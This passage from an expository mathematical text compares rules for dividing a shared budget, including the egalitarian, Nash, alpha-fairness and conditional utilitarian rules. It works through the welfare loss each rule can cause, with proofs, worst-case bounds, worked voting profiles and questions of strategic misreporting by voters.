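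For most combinations of $n$ and $m$, neither bound is exact. With 100 agents and ten alternatives, the bounds are 0.04 and 0.10, while the lowest possible ratio is 0.11. The formula gives the exact worst case whenever $m$ is at most $(n+1)/2$, because the lowest utility under the rule is at least $1/m$ and at least $1/(n-s+1)$, and no value of $s$ then gives a lower ratio.

Bertsimas and colleagues reach their bound with a communication network instead of a vote. Three links form a line. Three short connections use one link each, and two long connections use all three. Running only the short connections, each at a full speed of 1, gives the maximum total of 3. The egalitarian allocation gives all five connections a speed of 1/3, for a total of 5/3, or 0.56 of the maximum. The short connections are like a crowd who can all benefit at once, and each long connection is like an isolated agent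 whose share excludes everyone else.

### The supporting-hyperplane proof

The general theorem concerns the set of all lists of utilities that the agents can have at the same time. It assumes that this set is convex, meaning that the average of any two achievable lists is also achievable, which holds whenever outcomes can be mixed. It also assumes that every agent has the same highest achievable utility, which can be scaled to 1.

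Let $\varphi$ be the highest utility that all agents can have at once. The list in which everyone has $\varphi$ lies on the edge of the achievable set. A standard theorem about convex sets provides a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in higher dimensions, that touches the set at this point and has the whole set on one side. In terms of agents, this means that there are weights $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_n$, none negative and adding up to 1, such that every achievable list satisfies

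$$\gamma_1 u_1 + \dots + \gamma_n u_n \le \varphi.$$

Each agent can reach utility 1 in some outcome, so no single weight can exceed $\varphi$. This limits the total. In any achievable outcome, let each agent's shortfall be 1 minus her utility. The weighted sum of the shortfalls is at least $1 - \varphi$, and since no weight is above $\varphi$, the unweighted sum is at least $(1-\varphi)/\varphi$. Total utility is therefore at most $n + 1 - 1/\varphi$. The egalitarian outcome has a total of at least $n\varphi$, so

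$$\text{welfare ratio} \ \ge\ \frac{n\varphi}{n + 1 - 1/\varphi}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\varphi = 2/(n+1)$, where it equals $4n/(n+1)^2$.

In the four-voter profile, $\varphi$ is 0.6, and the weights are 0.2 each for agents 1, 2 and 3 and 0.4 for agent 4. The supporters of each alternative have a combined weight of 0.6, so no mixture can give all four agents more than 0.6. The proof caps total welfare at $5 - 1/0.6$, or 3.33, so the ratio must be at least 0.72, and it is actually 0.80.

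If the agents' highest achievable utilities differ, the theorem still holds with the bound multiplied by the average of these maxima divided by the largest. The theorem requires convexity, because if two agents cannot mix outcomes, the price of fairness can come arbitrarily close to 1.

### Essential services and the objection from numbers

Aziz and colleagues suggest that the rule suits a club that must offer its members important training. If ten members can come only on Tuesdays and one only on Thursdays, the ten can learn together, so they need no more sessions than the lone member does. It is then reasonable to treat a group with identical needs as one person.

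They argue that the number of supporters should matter in participatory budgeting or public broadcasting. If a third of residents want a sports centre and one resident wants a fountain, the larger group has a stronger claim on the budget, but the egalitarian rule ignores the difference. The rule also gives some people no reason to vote. Voting never makes a person worse off, but it cannot change the outcome if someone else has reported the same preferences. If people in this position don't vote, the ballots no longer show how much support each alternative has.

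Under the egalitarian rule, an agent can gain by misreporting her preferences. Aziz and colleagues give an example in which agent 1 likes a and b, agent 2 likes only b, and agent 3 likes only c. The rule gives b and c half each, so agent 1 has utility 1/2. If she claims to like only a, the rule gives each alternative a third, and her utility rises to 2/3 because she likes both a and b.

This trick fails if the organisers can exclude her from what she claims to dislike. A club can turn a member away on Thursdays if she said she could not come then, and a cable company can block channels for individual subscribers, but an over-the-air broadcaster cannot. With exclusion, agent 1 would benefit only from the third that goes to a.

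Aziz and colleagues prove that under exclusion no agent can gain by misreporting. An agent who claims to like more than she does gets no more of what she truly likes. An agent who hides some of her likes can use only the alternatives she still reports, and their total share never exceeds her utility from honest reporting. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong had already proved that, without exclusion, no rule can be Pareto efficient, satisfy individual fair share and make honesty always the best choice.

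When exclusion is impossible, the egalitarian rule is among the easier ones to exploit. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz and colleagues measure the factor by which an agent can multiply her utility by lying. This factor is never more than 2 under the Nash rule, but its maximum under the egalitarian rule grows in proportion to the number of alternatives. In simulated votes with 100 agents and ten alternatives, some agent could gain by lying under the egalitarian rule in 97% to 100% of profiles, depending on the random model, and the largest factor available to any agent averaged about 1.74. Agents could gain by lying just as often under the Nash rule, but the largest factor averaged below 1.2.

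### How much other rules cost the worst-off agent

Tang and colleagues measure both rules and guarantees by the utility of the worst-off agent. For each rule, they divide this utility by its value under the egalitarian rule and find the worst-case ratio for $n$ agents.

| Rule | Worst-case share of egalitarian welfare |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 1 |
| Random priority | $2/n$ |
| Nash | between $2/n - 1/n^2$ and $2/n$ |
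| Conditional utilitarian | between $1/n$ and $1/(n-3)$ |
| Utilitarian | 0 |

The limit of $2/n$ comes from a profile with a single dissenter, who gets $1/n$ under unanimous fair share and $1/2$ under the egalitarian rule. This loss can occur with only two alternatives, whereas the egalitarian rule always keeps more than half of total welfare in that case. Whether this loss is a drawback depends on whether one person in a hundred should control half of the budget.

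Random priority puts the agents in a random order and lets each in turn narrow the choice to alternatives she likes, skipping any agent who likes none of those left. It gives the worst-off agent at least $2/n$ of the egalitarian level. If that level is at most 1/2, this follows from individual fair share. If it is above 1/2, any two agents like some alternative in common, because otherwise their utilities could not both exceed 1/2. Each agent therefore has utility 1 whenever she comes first or second in the order, which has probability $2/n$.

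The Nash proof relies on a property of that rule's outcome. Divide each agent's utility under any other mixture by her utility under the Nash mixture, and the $n$ results add up to at most $n$. Take the egalitarian mixture as the other one, let $E$ be its lowest utility, and let $w$ be the lowest utility under the Nash rule. The Nash rule's worst-off agent contributes at least $E/w$ to the sum, and each of the others contributes at least $E$, since no utility exceeds 1. Hence

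$$\frac{E}{w} + (n-1)E \le n.$$

Individual fair share gives $w \ge 1/n$, so $E \ge (E/w)/n$. Substituting this into the second term gives $w/E \ge (2n-1)/n^2$, which is the lower figure in the table.

The conditional utilitarian rule can do about half as well, because each agent spends her share on the most popular alternative she likes, even when a slightly less popular one would include the agents left out. In Tang and colleagues' example, all agents but the last like one common alternative. For each pair of those agents, there is also an alternative that everyone except that pair likes. With 101 agents, the common alternative has 100 supporters and each of the others has 99, so the first 100 agents all spend their shares on the common one. The last agent gets a utility of only 1/101. Splitting the budget evenly over the other alternatives would give every agent at least 0.98.

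Research on private goods has found a similar pattern. *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* studies items that cannot be split, and requires that nobody prefer another person's bundle once one item is removed from it. In the worst case with $n$ agents, this requirement reduces total welfare to a fraction of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its maximum, but it reduces the utility of the worst-off agent to a fraction of order $1/n$. The Nash rule, which maximises the product of utilities, can leave the worst-off agent with an arbitrarily small fraction when there are three or more agents. With mixtures, it guarantees her nearly $2/n$.

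## The Nash rule and the rules between utilitarian and egalitarian

The utilitarian rule can leave a minority with nothing, and the egalitarian rule ignores how many agents share a preference. The Nash rule, which chooses the mixture with the highest product of utilities, avoids both problems. If any agent has utility 0, the product is 0, so the rule always gives everyone something. Large groups still count for more than small ones, because each member contributes a factor to the product.

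### Percentage gains and percentage losses

The Nash mixture maximises the product of the agents' utilities, so no small change to it has percentage gains that add up to more than its percentage losses. For example, a small change that raised one agent's utility by 2% and lowered another's by 1% would raise the product. Bertsimas and colleagues call this comparison of percentage gains and losses the Nash standard of comparison, after John Nash, who proposed the rule in 1950 for bargaining between two people. The rule favours agents with low utility, because an extra 0.01 is a 10% gain for an agent with utility 0.1 and a 1.25% gain for an agent with utility 0.8.

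The Nash rule's choice doesn't depend on the units of utility. Multiplying all of one agent's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same mixture has the highest product. Nash proved that, for two people, this is the only rule that is Pareto efficient, treats both alike, doesn't depend on the units and makes the same choice when some of the outcomes it did not choose become unavailable.

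Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the rule also maximises $\sum_i \ln u_i$. Let $u_i$ be the agents' utilities under the Nash mixture and $v_i$ their utilities under any other mixture. A small move towards the other mixture changes agent $i$'s utility by a percentage proportional to $(v_i - u_i)/u_i$. If these percentages added up to more than zero, the move would raise the product. Hence

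$$\sum_i \frac{v_i}{u_i} \le n.$$

With approval preferences, a mixture that spends everything on any single alternative gives that alternative's supporters $v_i = 1$ and everyone else 0. Comparing the Nash mixture with this one shows that the sum of $1/u_i$ over the alternative's supporters is at most $n$. The sum is exactly $n$ if the alternative receives any money in the Nash mixture, because the average of these sums, weighted by the Nash budget shares, is $\sum_i u_i/u_i = n$.

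### The Nash mixture in the earlier profiles

In the four-voter profile, b, c and d play identical roles, so we can give each a third of whatever a does not receive. If a has share $x$, agents 1, 2 and 3 each have utility $(1+2x)/3$ and agent 4 has $1-x$. The rule maximises

$$\left(\frac{1+2x}{3}\right)^3 (1-x).$$

Setting the derivative of the logarithm of the Nash product to zero gives $6/(1+2x) = 1/(1-x)$, so $x = 5/8$. The mixture puts 62.5% on a and 12.5% on each of b, c and d. The first three agents each have utility 0.75 and agent 4 has 0.375. The total is 2.625 out of a possible 3, a ratio of 0.875.

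Moving one more percentage point of the budget to alternative a, taken equally from the other three alternatives, would make agents 1, 2 and 3 gain about 0.89% each, or 2.67% in all, and agent 4 lose 2.67%. The Nash mixture gives alternative a the smallest share that average fair share allows in this profile, so some other mixtures that satisfy average fair share have higher welfare.

In the two-camp profile, the rule maximises $p \ln x + (1-p)\ln(1-x)$. The derivative is zero when $p/x = (1-p)/(1-x)$, which means $x = p$. Each camp gets a share equal to its size, as unanimous fair share requires. The lowest possible ratio is therefore again $2\sqrt{2} - 2$, or about 0.83, when $p$ is about 0.71.

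Aziz and colleagues extend this result in *Fair mixing* to any number of groups that like entirely different alternatives. Each group gets a share proportional to its size and divides it as if the other groups did not exist, because giving a group of $k$ agents a share $\lambda$ adds $k \ln \lambda$ to the sum of logarithms, whatever the group does with its share. In the chess club, the six Tuesday members keep 60% of the weeks even if the other four want four different evenings, whereas the egalitarian rule would give Tuesday a fifth of the weeks.

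The shares can be irrational numbers. Suppose five agents like {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b} and {a, c}. The Nash rule gives a share of $1/\sqrt{5}$, about 44.7%, to a, and about 27.6% each to b and c. No budget in whole cents can match these shares exactly, but Aziz and colleagues note in their paper on simple payment schemes that a computer can approximate them efficiently.

### How one inequality protects every group

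The inequality $\sum_i v_i/u_i \le n$ implies that the Nash rule has average fair share and is in the core. For average fair share, take $s$ agents who all like the same alternative. Summing over these agents, $\sum 1/u_i \le n$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $(\sum u_i)(\sum 1/u_i) \ge s^2$. Their total utility is therefore at least $s^2/n$, and their average is at least $s/n$.

To show that the outcome is in the core, suppose $s$ agents could spend their $s/n$ share of the budget so that some of them gained and none lost. Let $v_i$ be agent $i$'s utility if the whole budget followed their plan. Then $(s/n)v_i \ge u_i$ for each of them, with strict inequality for at least one. Each ratio $v_i/u_i$ would be at least $n/s$, and the $s$ ratios would add up to more than $n$, which contradicts the earlier inequality.

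The rule also gives a natural way to divide the cost. Each agent spends her $1/n$ of the budget on the alternatives she likes, in proportion to their shares in the Nash mixture, so she pays $x_a/(n u_i)$ towards alternative a. The supporters of a together pay $x_a \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum 1/u_i$, which equals $x_a$ because the sum of $1/u_i$ over the supporters is $n$ for every alternative that receives money. In the four-voter profile, agents 1, 2 and 3 each pay a third of the cost of a. Agent 4 pays two thirds of the cost of each of b, c and d, and the other supporter of each pays the remaining third.

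These fractions work like personal prices. Agent 4 pays two thirds of the cost of anything she likes, so her quarter of the budget can buy at most 0.375 of the total, which she already has. Economists call this a Lindahl equilibrium. Aziz and colleagues credit Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) with interpreting the Nash rule this way.

### The worst case for the Nash rule

For approval preferences, Michorzewski and colleagues put the worst-case ratio of the Nash rule between $2/\sqrt{m} - 2/m$ and $2/\sqrt{m}$, the limits implied by its fairness guarantees. With 25 alternatives, these limits are 0.32 and 0.40, and the sharper lower bound $2/(1+\sqrt{m})$ gives the exact value, 1/3. This worst case occurs when six agents like only alternative $a$ and 24 others each like only one alternative that nobody else likes. The Nash rule then gives $a$ 20% of the budget, and total welfare is 2 out of a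 possible 6. With the same number of alternatives, the egalitarian rule's ratio can fall almost to 0.04.

There is also a bound that depends on the number of agents. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that the ratio is at least

$$\frac{2\sqrt{n} - 1}{n}$$

under the same assumptions as their egalitarian bound, with every agent's highest achievable utility again scaled to 1.

A short proof compares the Nash utilities $u_i$ with the utilities $v_i$ under the utilitarian rule, whose total we call $T$. Split the Nash total into two parts:

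$$\sum_i u_i = \sum_i v_i u_i + \sum_i (1 - v_i) u_i.$$

Since $\sum v_i/u_i \le n$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes the first part at least $T^2/n$. For the second part, every $u_i$ is at least $1/n$, because comparing the Nash mixture with agent $i$'s favourite outcome gives $1/u_i \le n$. The second part is therefore at least $(n - T)/n$. Adding the two and dividing by $T$ gives

$$\text{welfare ratio} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{n}\left(T + \frac{n}{T} - 1\right).$$

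The right-hand side is smallest at $T = \sqrt{n}$, where it equals the bound. With 100 agents, the worst profile has ten agents who like only $a$ and 90 who each like a private alternative. The Nash rule gives 10% of the budget to $a$ and 1% to each private alternative, so total welfare is 1.9 out of a possible 10.

### The exact bound for any number of agents

The bound is exact when $\sqrt{n}$ is a whole number and otherwise slightly overstates the possible loss. The 2025 manuscript *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* explains the gap and removes it. When $T = \sqrt{n}$ is not a whole number, the profile needed to reach the bound has an agent who is partly satisfied under the utilitarian rule. The first part of the proof is tight only if her Nash utility is $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the second only if it is $1/n$, so the two parts cannot both be tight.

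For three or more agents, replacing $T$ with the whole number $s$ that minimises the result gives the exact worst case. Approval preferences are enough to reach it, with $s$ agents who like one alternative and $n - s$ isolated agents. The table shows the lowest possible ratios.

| Agents | Egalitarian rule | Nash rule, 2011 bound | Nash rule, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
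| 6 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The relative improvement has local peaks when the number of agents is the product of two consecutive whole numbers, such as 2, 6 or 12. For two agents, the largest possible loss is $(2-\sqrt{3})/4$, or 6.7%, compared with 8.6% under the older bound.

With two agents and approval preferences, the Nash rule loses no total utility, so this worst case needs graded utilities. Suppose agent 1 values a at 1 and b at 0, while agent 2 values a at 0.27 and b at 1. Spending everything on a gives the highest total utility, 1.27. The Nash rule spends 68% on a and 32% on b, which gives agent 1 a utility of 0.68 and agent 2 a utility of 0.50. The total is 1.18, or 93.3% of the maximum. This is the same worst-case ratio as in Caragiannis and colleagues' cake-cutting result for two people.

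### A family of rules with one parameter

The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules all belong to a family that has a single parameter, $a \ge 0$. Each rule maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-a}}{1-a},$$

with $\ln u_i$ in place of the fraction when $a = 1$. Setting $a = 0$ gives the utilitarian rule, $a = 1$ gives the Nash rule, and as $a$ grows without limit the outcome approaches that of the egalitarian rule.

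A small gain for an agent with utility $u$ counts $u^{-a}$ times as much as the same gain for an agent with utility 1. If one agent has utility 0.2 and another has 0.8, a small gain counts equally for both when $a = 0$. It counts twice as much for the poorer agent when $a = 1/2$, four times as much when $a = 1$, and 16 times as much when $a = 2$. Economists therefore call $a$ the inequality aversion parameter.

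Researchers who study communication networks call this family α-fairness. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) uses an equivalent form, the generalised mean, whose parameter is $p = 1 - a$. The utilitarian rule is $p = 1$, the Nash rule is the limit $p \to 0$ and the egalitarian rule is the limit $p \to -\infty$.

In the chess club, six members want Tuesday and four want Thursday. If Tuesday gets share $x$, the best $x$ satisfies $6x^{-a} = 4(1-x)^{-a}$, so

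$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{6}{4}\right)^{1/a}.$$

With $a = 1/2$, the ratio of Tuesdays to Thursdays is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. With $a = 2$, it is $\sqrt{1.5}$, about 1.22. The table compares this vote with one where the camps have nine members and one member.

| $a$ | 6 to 4: larger camp's share | 6 to 4: welfare ratio | 9 to 1: lone member's share | 9 to 1: welfare ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
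| 1/2 | 69% | 0.90 | 1.2% | 0.99 |
| 1 (Nash) | 60% | 0.87 | 10% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.85 | 25% | 0.78 |
| Egalitarian limit | 50% | 0.83 | 50% | 0.56 |

In the 6-to-4 vote, every rule from $a = 1/2$ to the egalitarian limit has a ratio between 0.83 and 0.90, so the choice of $a$ hardly affects total welfare. In the 9-to-1 vote, the same rules have ratios from 0.56 to 0.99.

### How the welfare loss grows with the parameter

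Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended their earlier bounds to the whole family. Under the same assumptions, convexity and equal maximum utilities, the welfare ratio for any $a > 0$ is at least

$$\min_{1 \le s \le n}\ \frac{s^{1+1/a} + n - s}{s^{1+1/a} + s(n-s)}.$$

When $s$ is a whole number, the fraction is the exact ratio for an approval profile in which a crowd of $s$ agents likes only one alternative and $n - s$ isolated agents each have a private one. In that profile, the rule gives the crowd's alternative $s^{1/a}$ times as much as each private alternative. Total welfare is then

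$$\frac{s \cdot s^{1/a} + (n-s)}{s^{1/a} + (n-s)},$$

and dividing by the best possible welfare, $s$, gives the formula. With $a = 1$, the minimum is the Nash bound, and as $a$ grows without limit it becomes the egalitarian bound $4n/(n+1)^2$.

For large $n$, the fraction is roughly $s^{1/a}/n + 1/s$. The first term rises with $s$ and the second falls, and they are equal at $s = n^{a/(1+a)}$. The worst-case ratio therefore shrinks in proportion to $n^{-a/(1+a)}$, which is $n^{-1/3}$ for $a = 1/2$, $n^{-1/2}$ for the Nash rule and $n^{-2/3}$ for $a = 2$. The bound is close to exact for other values of $a$ too. The examples that Bertsimas and colleagues constructed came within 0.005 of it on average, and the largest gap was 0.023.

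The same paper also measures how far the worst-off agent's utility can fall below its egalitarian level. In the worst case, she keeps a fraction of order $n^{-1/a}$ of that level. The next table gives both worst cases for 100 agents.

| $a$ | Lowest welfare ratio | Worst-off agent's lowest share of her egalitarian utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.36 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
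| Egalitarian limit | 0.04 | 1 |

Moving from the Nash rule to $a = 1/2$ nearly doubles the guaranteed welfare but cuts the worst-off agent's guarantee to about a hundredth.

Michorzewski and colleagues derived the same rate with the number of alternatives, $m$, in place of $n$. They write the family as $u^{\alpha}$, so their $\alpha$ is $1 - a$. Their guarantee for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is of order $m^{1/(2-\alpha) - 1}$, which equals $m^{-a/(1+a)}$.

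Their proof divides the alternatives into popular and unpopular ones. Let $s$ be the number of supporters of the most popular alternative, and let $\kappa = \tfrac{1}{2}m^{-a/(1+a)}$. If those supporters' average utility is at least $\kappa$, welfare is at least $\kappa s$ and the ratio is at least $\kappa$.

Now suppose their average is below $\kappa$. At the rule's mixture, the sum of $u_i^{-a}$ over an alternative's supporters is the same for every alternative that receives money, and no higher for any other. For the most popular alternative, this sum is more than $s\kappa^{-a}$. If an alternative receives more than $1/(2m)$ of the budget, each of its supporters has a utility above $1/(2m)$ and adds less than $(2m)^a$ to the sum. To match the most popular alternative's sum, it must therefore have more than $s\kappa^{-a}(2m)^{-a}$ supporters, which equals $2\kappa s$ for this choice of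 $\kappa$.

Alternatives with fewer than $2\kappa s$ supporters therefore receive at most $1/(2m)$ each, and at most half of the budget together. At least half goes to alternatives with $2\kappa s$ or more supporters, which produces welfare of at least $\kappa s$, so the ratio is at least $\kappa$ in this case too.

The factor of one half in $\kappa$ is a by-product of the proof, and the actual worst-case ratio is higher. With 1,000 alternatives, a crowd of about eight agents and 999 isolated ones reduces the ratio under $a = 1/2$ to 0.18. For the Nash rule, a crowd of about 33 reduces it to 0.06.

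### Small groups lose their guarantees first

For $a$ between 0 and 1, Michorzewski and colleagues show that any $s$ agents who like a common alternative have an average utility of at least

$$\left(\frac{s}{n}\right)^{1/a}.$$

The argument resembles the one for average fair share. The sum of $u_i^{-a}$ over the group is at most the sum of $u_i^{1-a}$ over all agents, which is at most $n$ because no utility exceeds 1. If the group's average were below the stated level, the first sum would exceed $n$.

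As $a$ rises towards 1, the guarantee approaches $s/n$, which is average fair share. With $a = 1/2$, the guarantee is $(s/n)^2$. A group with half of the agents is then guaranteed an average utility of 0.25, compared with 0.5 under the Nash rule. A group with a tenth of the agents is guaranteed 0.01, compared with 0.1, so the smaller group loses a larger share of its guarantee. With $a = 1/4$, the guarantees fall to 0.06 and 0.0001.

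This loss can occur in practice. In the 9-to-1 vote with $a = 1/2$, the lone member gets 1.2% of the weeks, barely above the guaranteed 1%. Because these rules can break individual fair share, the limit of $2/\sqrt{m}$ on the welfare that a fair rule can promise does not apply to them.

Above $a = 1$, large camps get less than their proportional share. With $a = 2$, a camp of nine agents out of ten gets 75% of the weeks, and in the egalitarian limit it gets half. The ratio of two camps' shares is the ratio of their sizes raised to the power $1/a$, so only $a = 1$ gives every camp its proportional share.

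Even among all rules that maximise $\sum_i f(u_i)$ for a smooth, increasing function $f$, only the Nash rule always gives each camp its proportional share. Suppose several camps each like a different alternative, and a camp with a fraction $q$ of the agents gets utility $q$. At the best mixture, moving money between camps cannot help, so $q f'(q)$ must be the same for all of them. Since camps can have any size, $f'(q)$ must be a constant divided by $q$, so $f$ is a logarithm. Michorzewski and colleagues attribute the original result, for group fair share, to the early working paper by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong.

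Similarly, earlier work had shown that for private goods that cannot be split, the Nash rule is the only rule of this type that always satisfies envy-freeness up to one good, meaning that removing a single item is enough to end any envy. *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) proved that this remains true in several restricted settings, such as when all goods are identical. If all utilities are whole numbers, however, several other rules also satisfy the condition.

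### Honest voting within the family

In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues prove that an agent always gains by voting under the Nash rule, unless she would have had utility 1 without voting. The egalitarian rule lacks this property.

An agent can gain by lying under the Nash rule even when the organisers exclude her from alternatives she claims to dislike. Aziz and colleagues prove this with an example of 860 agents and four alternatives, and a computer search found another with 36 agents.

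In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz and colleagues show that lying can increase an agent's utility by at most a factor of 2 under the Nash rule, and that no rule with average fair share has a lower maximum. Nor does any rule that maximises a sum of strictly concave functions of the agents' utilities, which includes every member of the family with $a > 0$. Choosing a smaller positive $a$ therefore raises the welfare guarantee but cannot bring the maximum gain from lying below 2. Only the utilitarian rule, at $a = 0$, always makes honesty the best choice.

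### Choosing a value of the parameter

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that a planner could set the largest welfare loss she will accept and then choose the highest $a$ that keeps the loss within that limit. With four parties, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 18% for $a = 1/2$, 25% for the Nash rule, 30% for $a = 2$ and 36% in the egalitarian limit. A cap of 20% allows $a$ up to about 0.6. Bertsimas and colleagues recommend an $a$ of about 1 for this cap, which they read from a graph, but the loss can reach 25% at $a = 1$.

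The planner could also balance the two kinds of loss by choosing $a = 2$, where the worst-off party can lose 32% of the utility she would get under the egalitarian rule and total welfare can fall by 30%. Bertsimas and colleagues argue that, with four parties, only values between about 0.5 and 2 are worth considering. Above 2, the possible welfare loss grows so little that the planner might as well use the egalitarian rule. Below 0.5, the worst-off party has so little protection that the planner might as well use the utilitarian rule.

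This advice is based on worst cases, which may be far from the actual problem. Bertsimas and colleagues defend the advice for decisions where the parties would otherwise argue over which past data to use. Their example is again air traffic, where the value of $a$ would apply to many different schedules and each airline would prefer the historical days that favour it.

They also tested the family on real flight data, with four airlines, 54 airports and about 4,000 flights a day. An airline's utility was the minutes of delay it saved compared with existing practice, which assigns landing slots in the order of the original schedule. On two days of severe weather, the utilitarian schedule cut total delay by roughly 10%, but some airlines saved nothing. The egalitarian schedule gave all four airlines almost the same saving. The total saving fell as $a$ rose, but the loss was relatively small.

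## Rules that give each agent an equal share of control

The agents could produce the Nash mixture if each allocated $1/n$ of the budget to alternatives she likes, in the right proportions. Other rules give each agent control of $1/n$ of the budget and specify only how she allocates it. The simplest is the random dictator, which draws one agent at random and lets her choose the outcome. When the group divides time or money rather than holding a lottery, each agent controls $1/n$ of the total.

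If every agent likes exactly one alternative, giving agents equal shares of control fully determines the outcome. Each alternative gets a share proportional to its number of supporters, as under the Nash rule. An agent who likes several alternatives benefits equally whichever of them she gives her share to, but her choice affects everyone else.

### Three ways to spend an equal share

*Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* (Duddy, 2015) introduced the conditional utilitarian rule, in which each agent gives her share to the most popular alternative she likes, splitting it evenly if several tie. In the four-voter profile, agents 1, 2 and 3 give their shares to a, which has three supporters. Agent 4 likes b, c and d, which have two supporters each, so she splits her 25% share evenly among them. The mixture is 75% for a and 8.3% for each of the others. Total welfare is 2.75 out of a possible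 3, a ratio of 0.92.

Under random priority, agents take turns narrowing the choice, in random order. In the four-voter profile, the first two agents settle the outcome. Half of the time, both are among agents 1, 2 and 3, and the outcome is a. Otherwise, one of them is agent 4, and the outcome is the alternative they both like. The mixture is therefore 50% for a and 16.7% for each of b, c and d, and the ratio is 0.83.

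Under uncoordinated equal shares, each agent splits her share evenly among everything she likes, regardless of other agents' preferences. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each give half of their quarter to a, so a gets 37.5% and each other alternative gets 20.8%. Total welfare is 2.375, a ratio of 0.79. Michorzewski and colleagues report 66% for this rule in a figure, but this does not fit the shares printed in the same figure, because a ratio of two thirds would mean that a received nothing.

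| Rule | Share of a | Agent 4's utility | Welfare ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Nash | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.88 |
| Random priority | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Egalitarian | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Uncoordinated equal shares | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.79 |

### Why the conditional utilitarian rule never has less welfare than the Nash rule

A unit of budget spent on an alternative with $s_a$ supporters adds $s_a$ to total welfare. An agent who divides her $1/n$ among several alternatives therefore adds $1/n$ times a weighted average of their numbers of supporters. This average is highest when she spends only on the most popular alternative she likes. One agent's spending does not restrict another's, so the group maximises welfare when every agent does this. The total is then

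$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{a \text{ liked by } i} s_a.$$

In the four-voter profile, this is $(3+3+3+2)/4 = 2.75$.

The conditional utilitarian rule thus has the highest welfare of all mixtures that the agents could produce by each assigning a share of $1/n$ to alternatives they like. The Nash mixture is one of these, so its welfare is never higher. The same is true of random priority, because each agent is first in the order with probability $1/n$ and always likes the outcome when she is. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) calls such mixtures decomposable and applies the idea to donors who contribute different amounts of money.

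A mixture is decomposable exactly when it has group fair share, so no rule with group fair share loses less welfare on any profile than the conditional utilitarian rule does.

The lower bound of $2/(1+\sqrt{m})$ that average fair share implies for the Nash rule also holds for the conditional utilitarian rule, which does not satisfy average fair share. Its worst case is no better than the Nash rule's, because in the profiles where the Nash rule does worst, each agent likes only one alternative and the two rules choose the same mixture. The conditional utilitarian rule can do better only when some agents like more than one alternative, and in simulated votes it usually does.

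Uncoordinated equal shares has a weaker guarantee. Michorzewski and colleagues prove that its worst-case ratio is at most of order $m^{-2/3}$. A smaller version of their construction has 500 agents and 101 alternatives. In it, 100 agents like alternative a. Each of them also likes four of the other 100 alternatives, arranged so that each of those alternatives has four supporters in this group. Each of the other alternatives also has four supporters who like nothing else, for a total of eight.

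Under the conditional utilitarian rule, the crowd spends its fifth of the budget on a, and the ratio is 0.26. Under the even split, the crowd spends only a fifth of its share on a, so a gets 4% of the budget and the ratio is 0.12. All the agents still spend only on alternatives they like, but the crowd spends most of its share on alternatives that eight people like instead of on a, which a hundred people like.

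### High total welfare without Pareto efficiency

The conditional utilitarian rule maximises welfare only among decomposable mixtures, and a mixture outside this set may help someone and hurt nobody. Aziz and colleagues show this in *Fair mixing* with the five-agent profile that also appears in Moulin's slides. The table leaves out alternative e, which never receives anything:

| | a | b | c | d |
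|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Agents 1, 2 and 5 put their shares on d. Agent 3 splits her share between a and b, and agent 4 splits hers between a and c. The resulting mixture is 20% for a, 10% each for b and c, and 60% for d, which gives agents 1 to 5 utilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. Moving b's 10% to d and c's 10% to a would raise agent 1's utility to 0.7 without changing anyone else's.

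The improved mixture, 70% for d and 30% for a, is not decomposable, because agents 3 and 4 own 40% of the budget and like only a, b and c, which together get 30%. The inefficiency arises because agents 3 and 4 split their shares. They could both have spent everything on a, and agents 2 and 5 would then not have benefited incidentally from b and c.

The Nash rule gives 60% to d and 40% to a, with utilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Its total is 2.6, the same as under the conditional utilitarian rule, so both have a welfare ratio of 0.87, but only the Nash mixture is Pareto efficient. This is possible because total welfare depends only on how the budget is split between alternatives with three supporters and those with two, whereas Pareto efficiency depends on which agents those supporters are.

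The two measures are connected in one direction. If a mixture has a welfare ratio of $r$, no other mixture can multiply every agent's utility by more than $1/r$, because the total would then exceed the maximum. A high ratio therefore rules out a large gain for everyone at once, but not a gain for one agent.

### How large the inefficiency can become

Aziz and colleagues measure inefficiency by the largest factor by which another mixture could multiply every agent's utility. For the conditional utilitarian rule with five or more agents, the inverse of this factor is always at least

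$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{3}{n^{1/3}}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n^{1/3}}\right).$$

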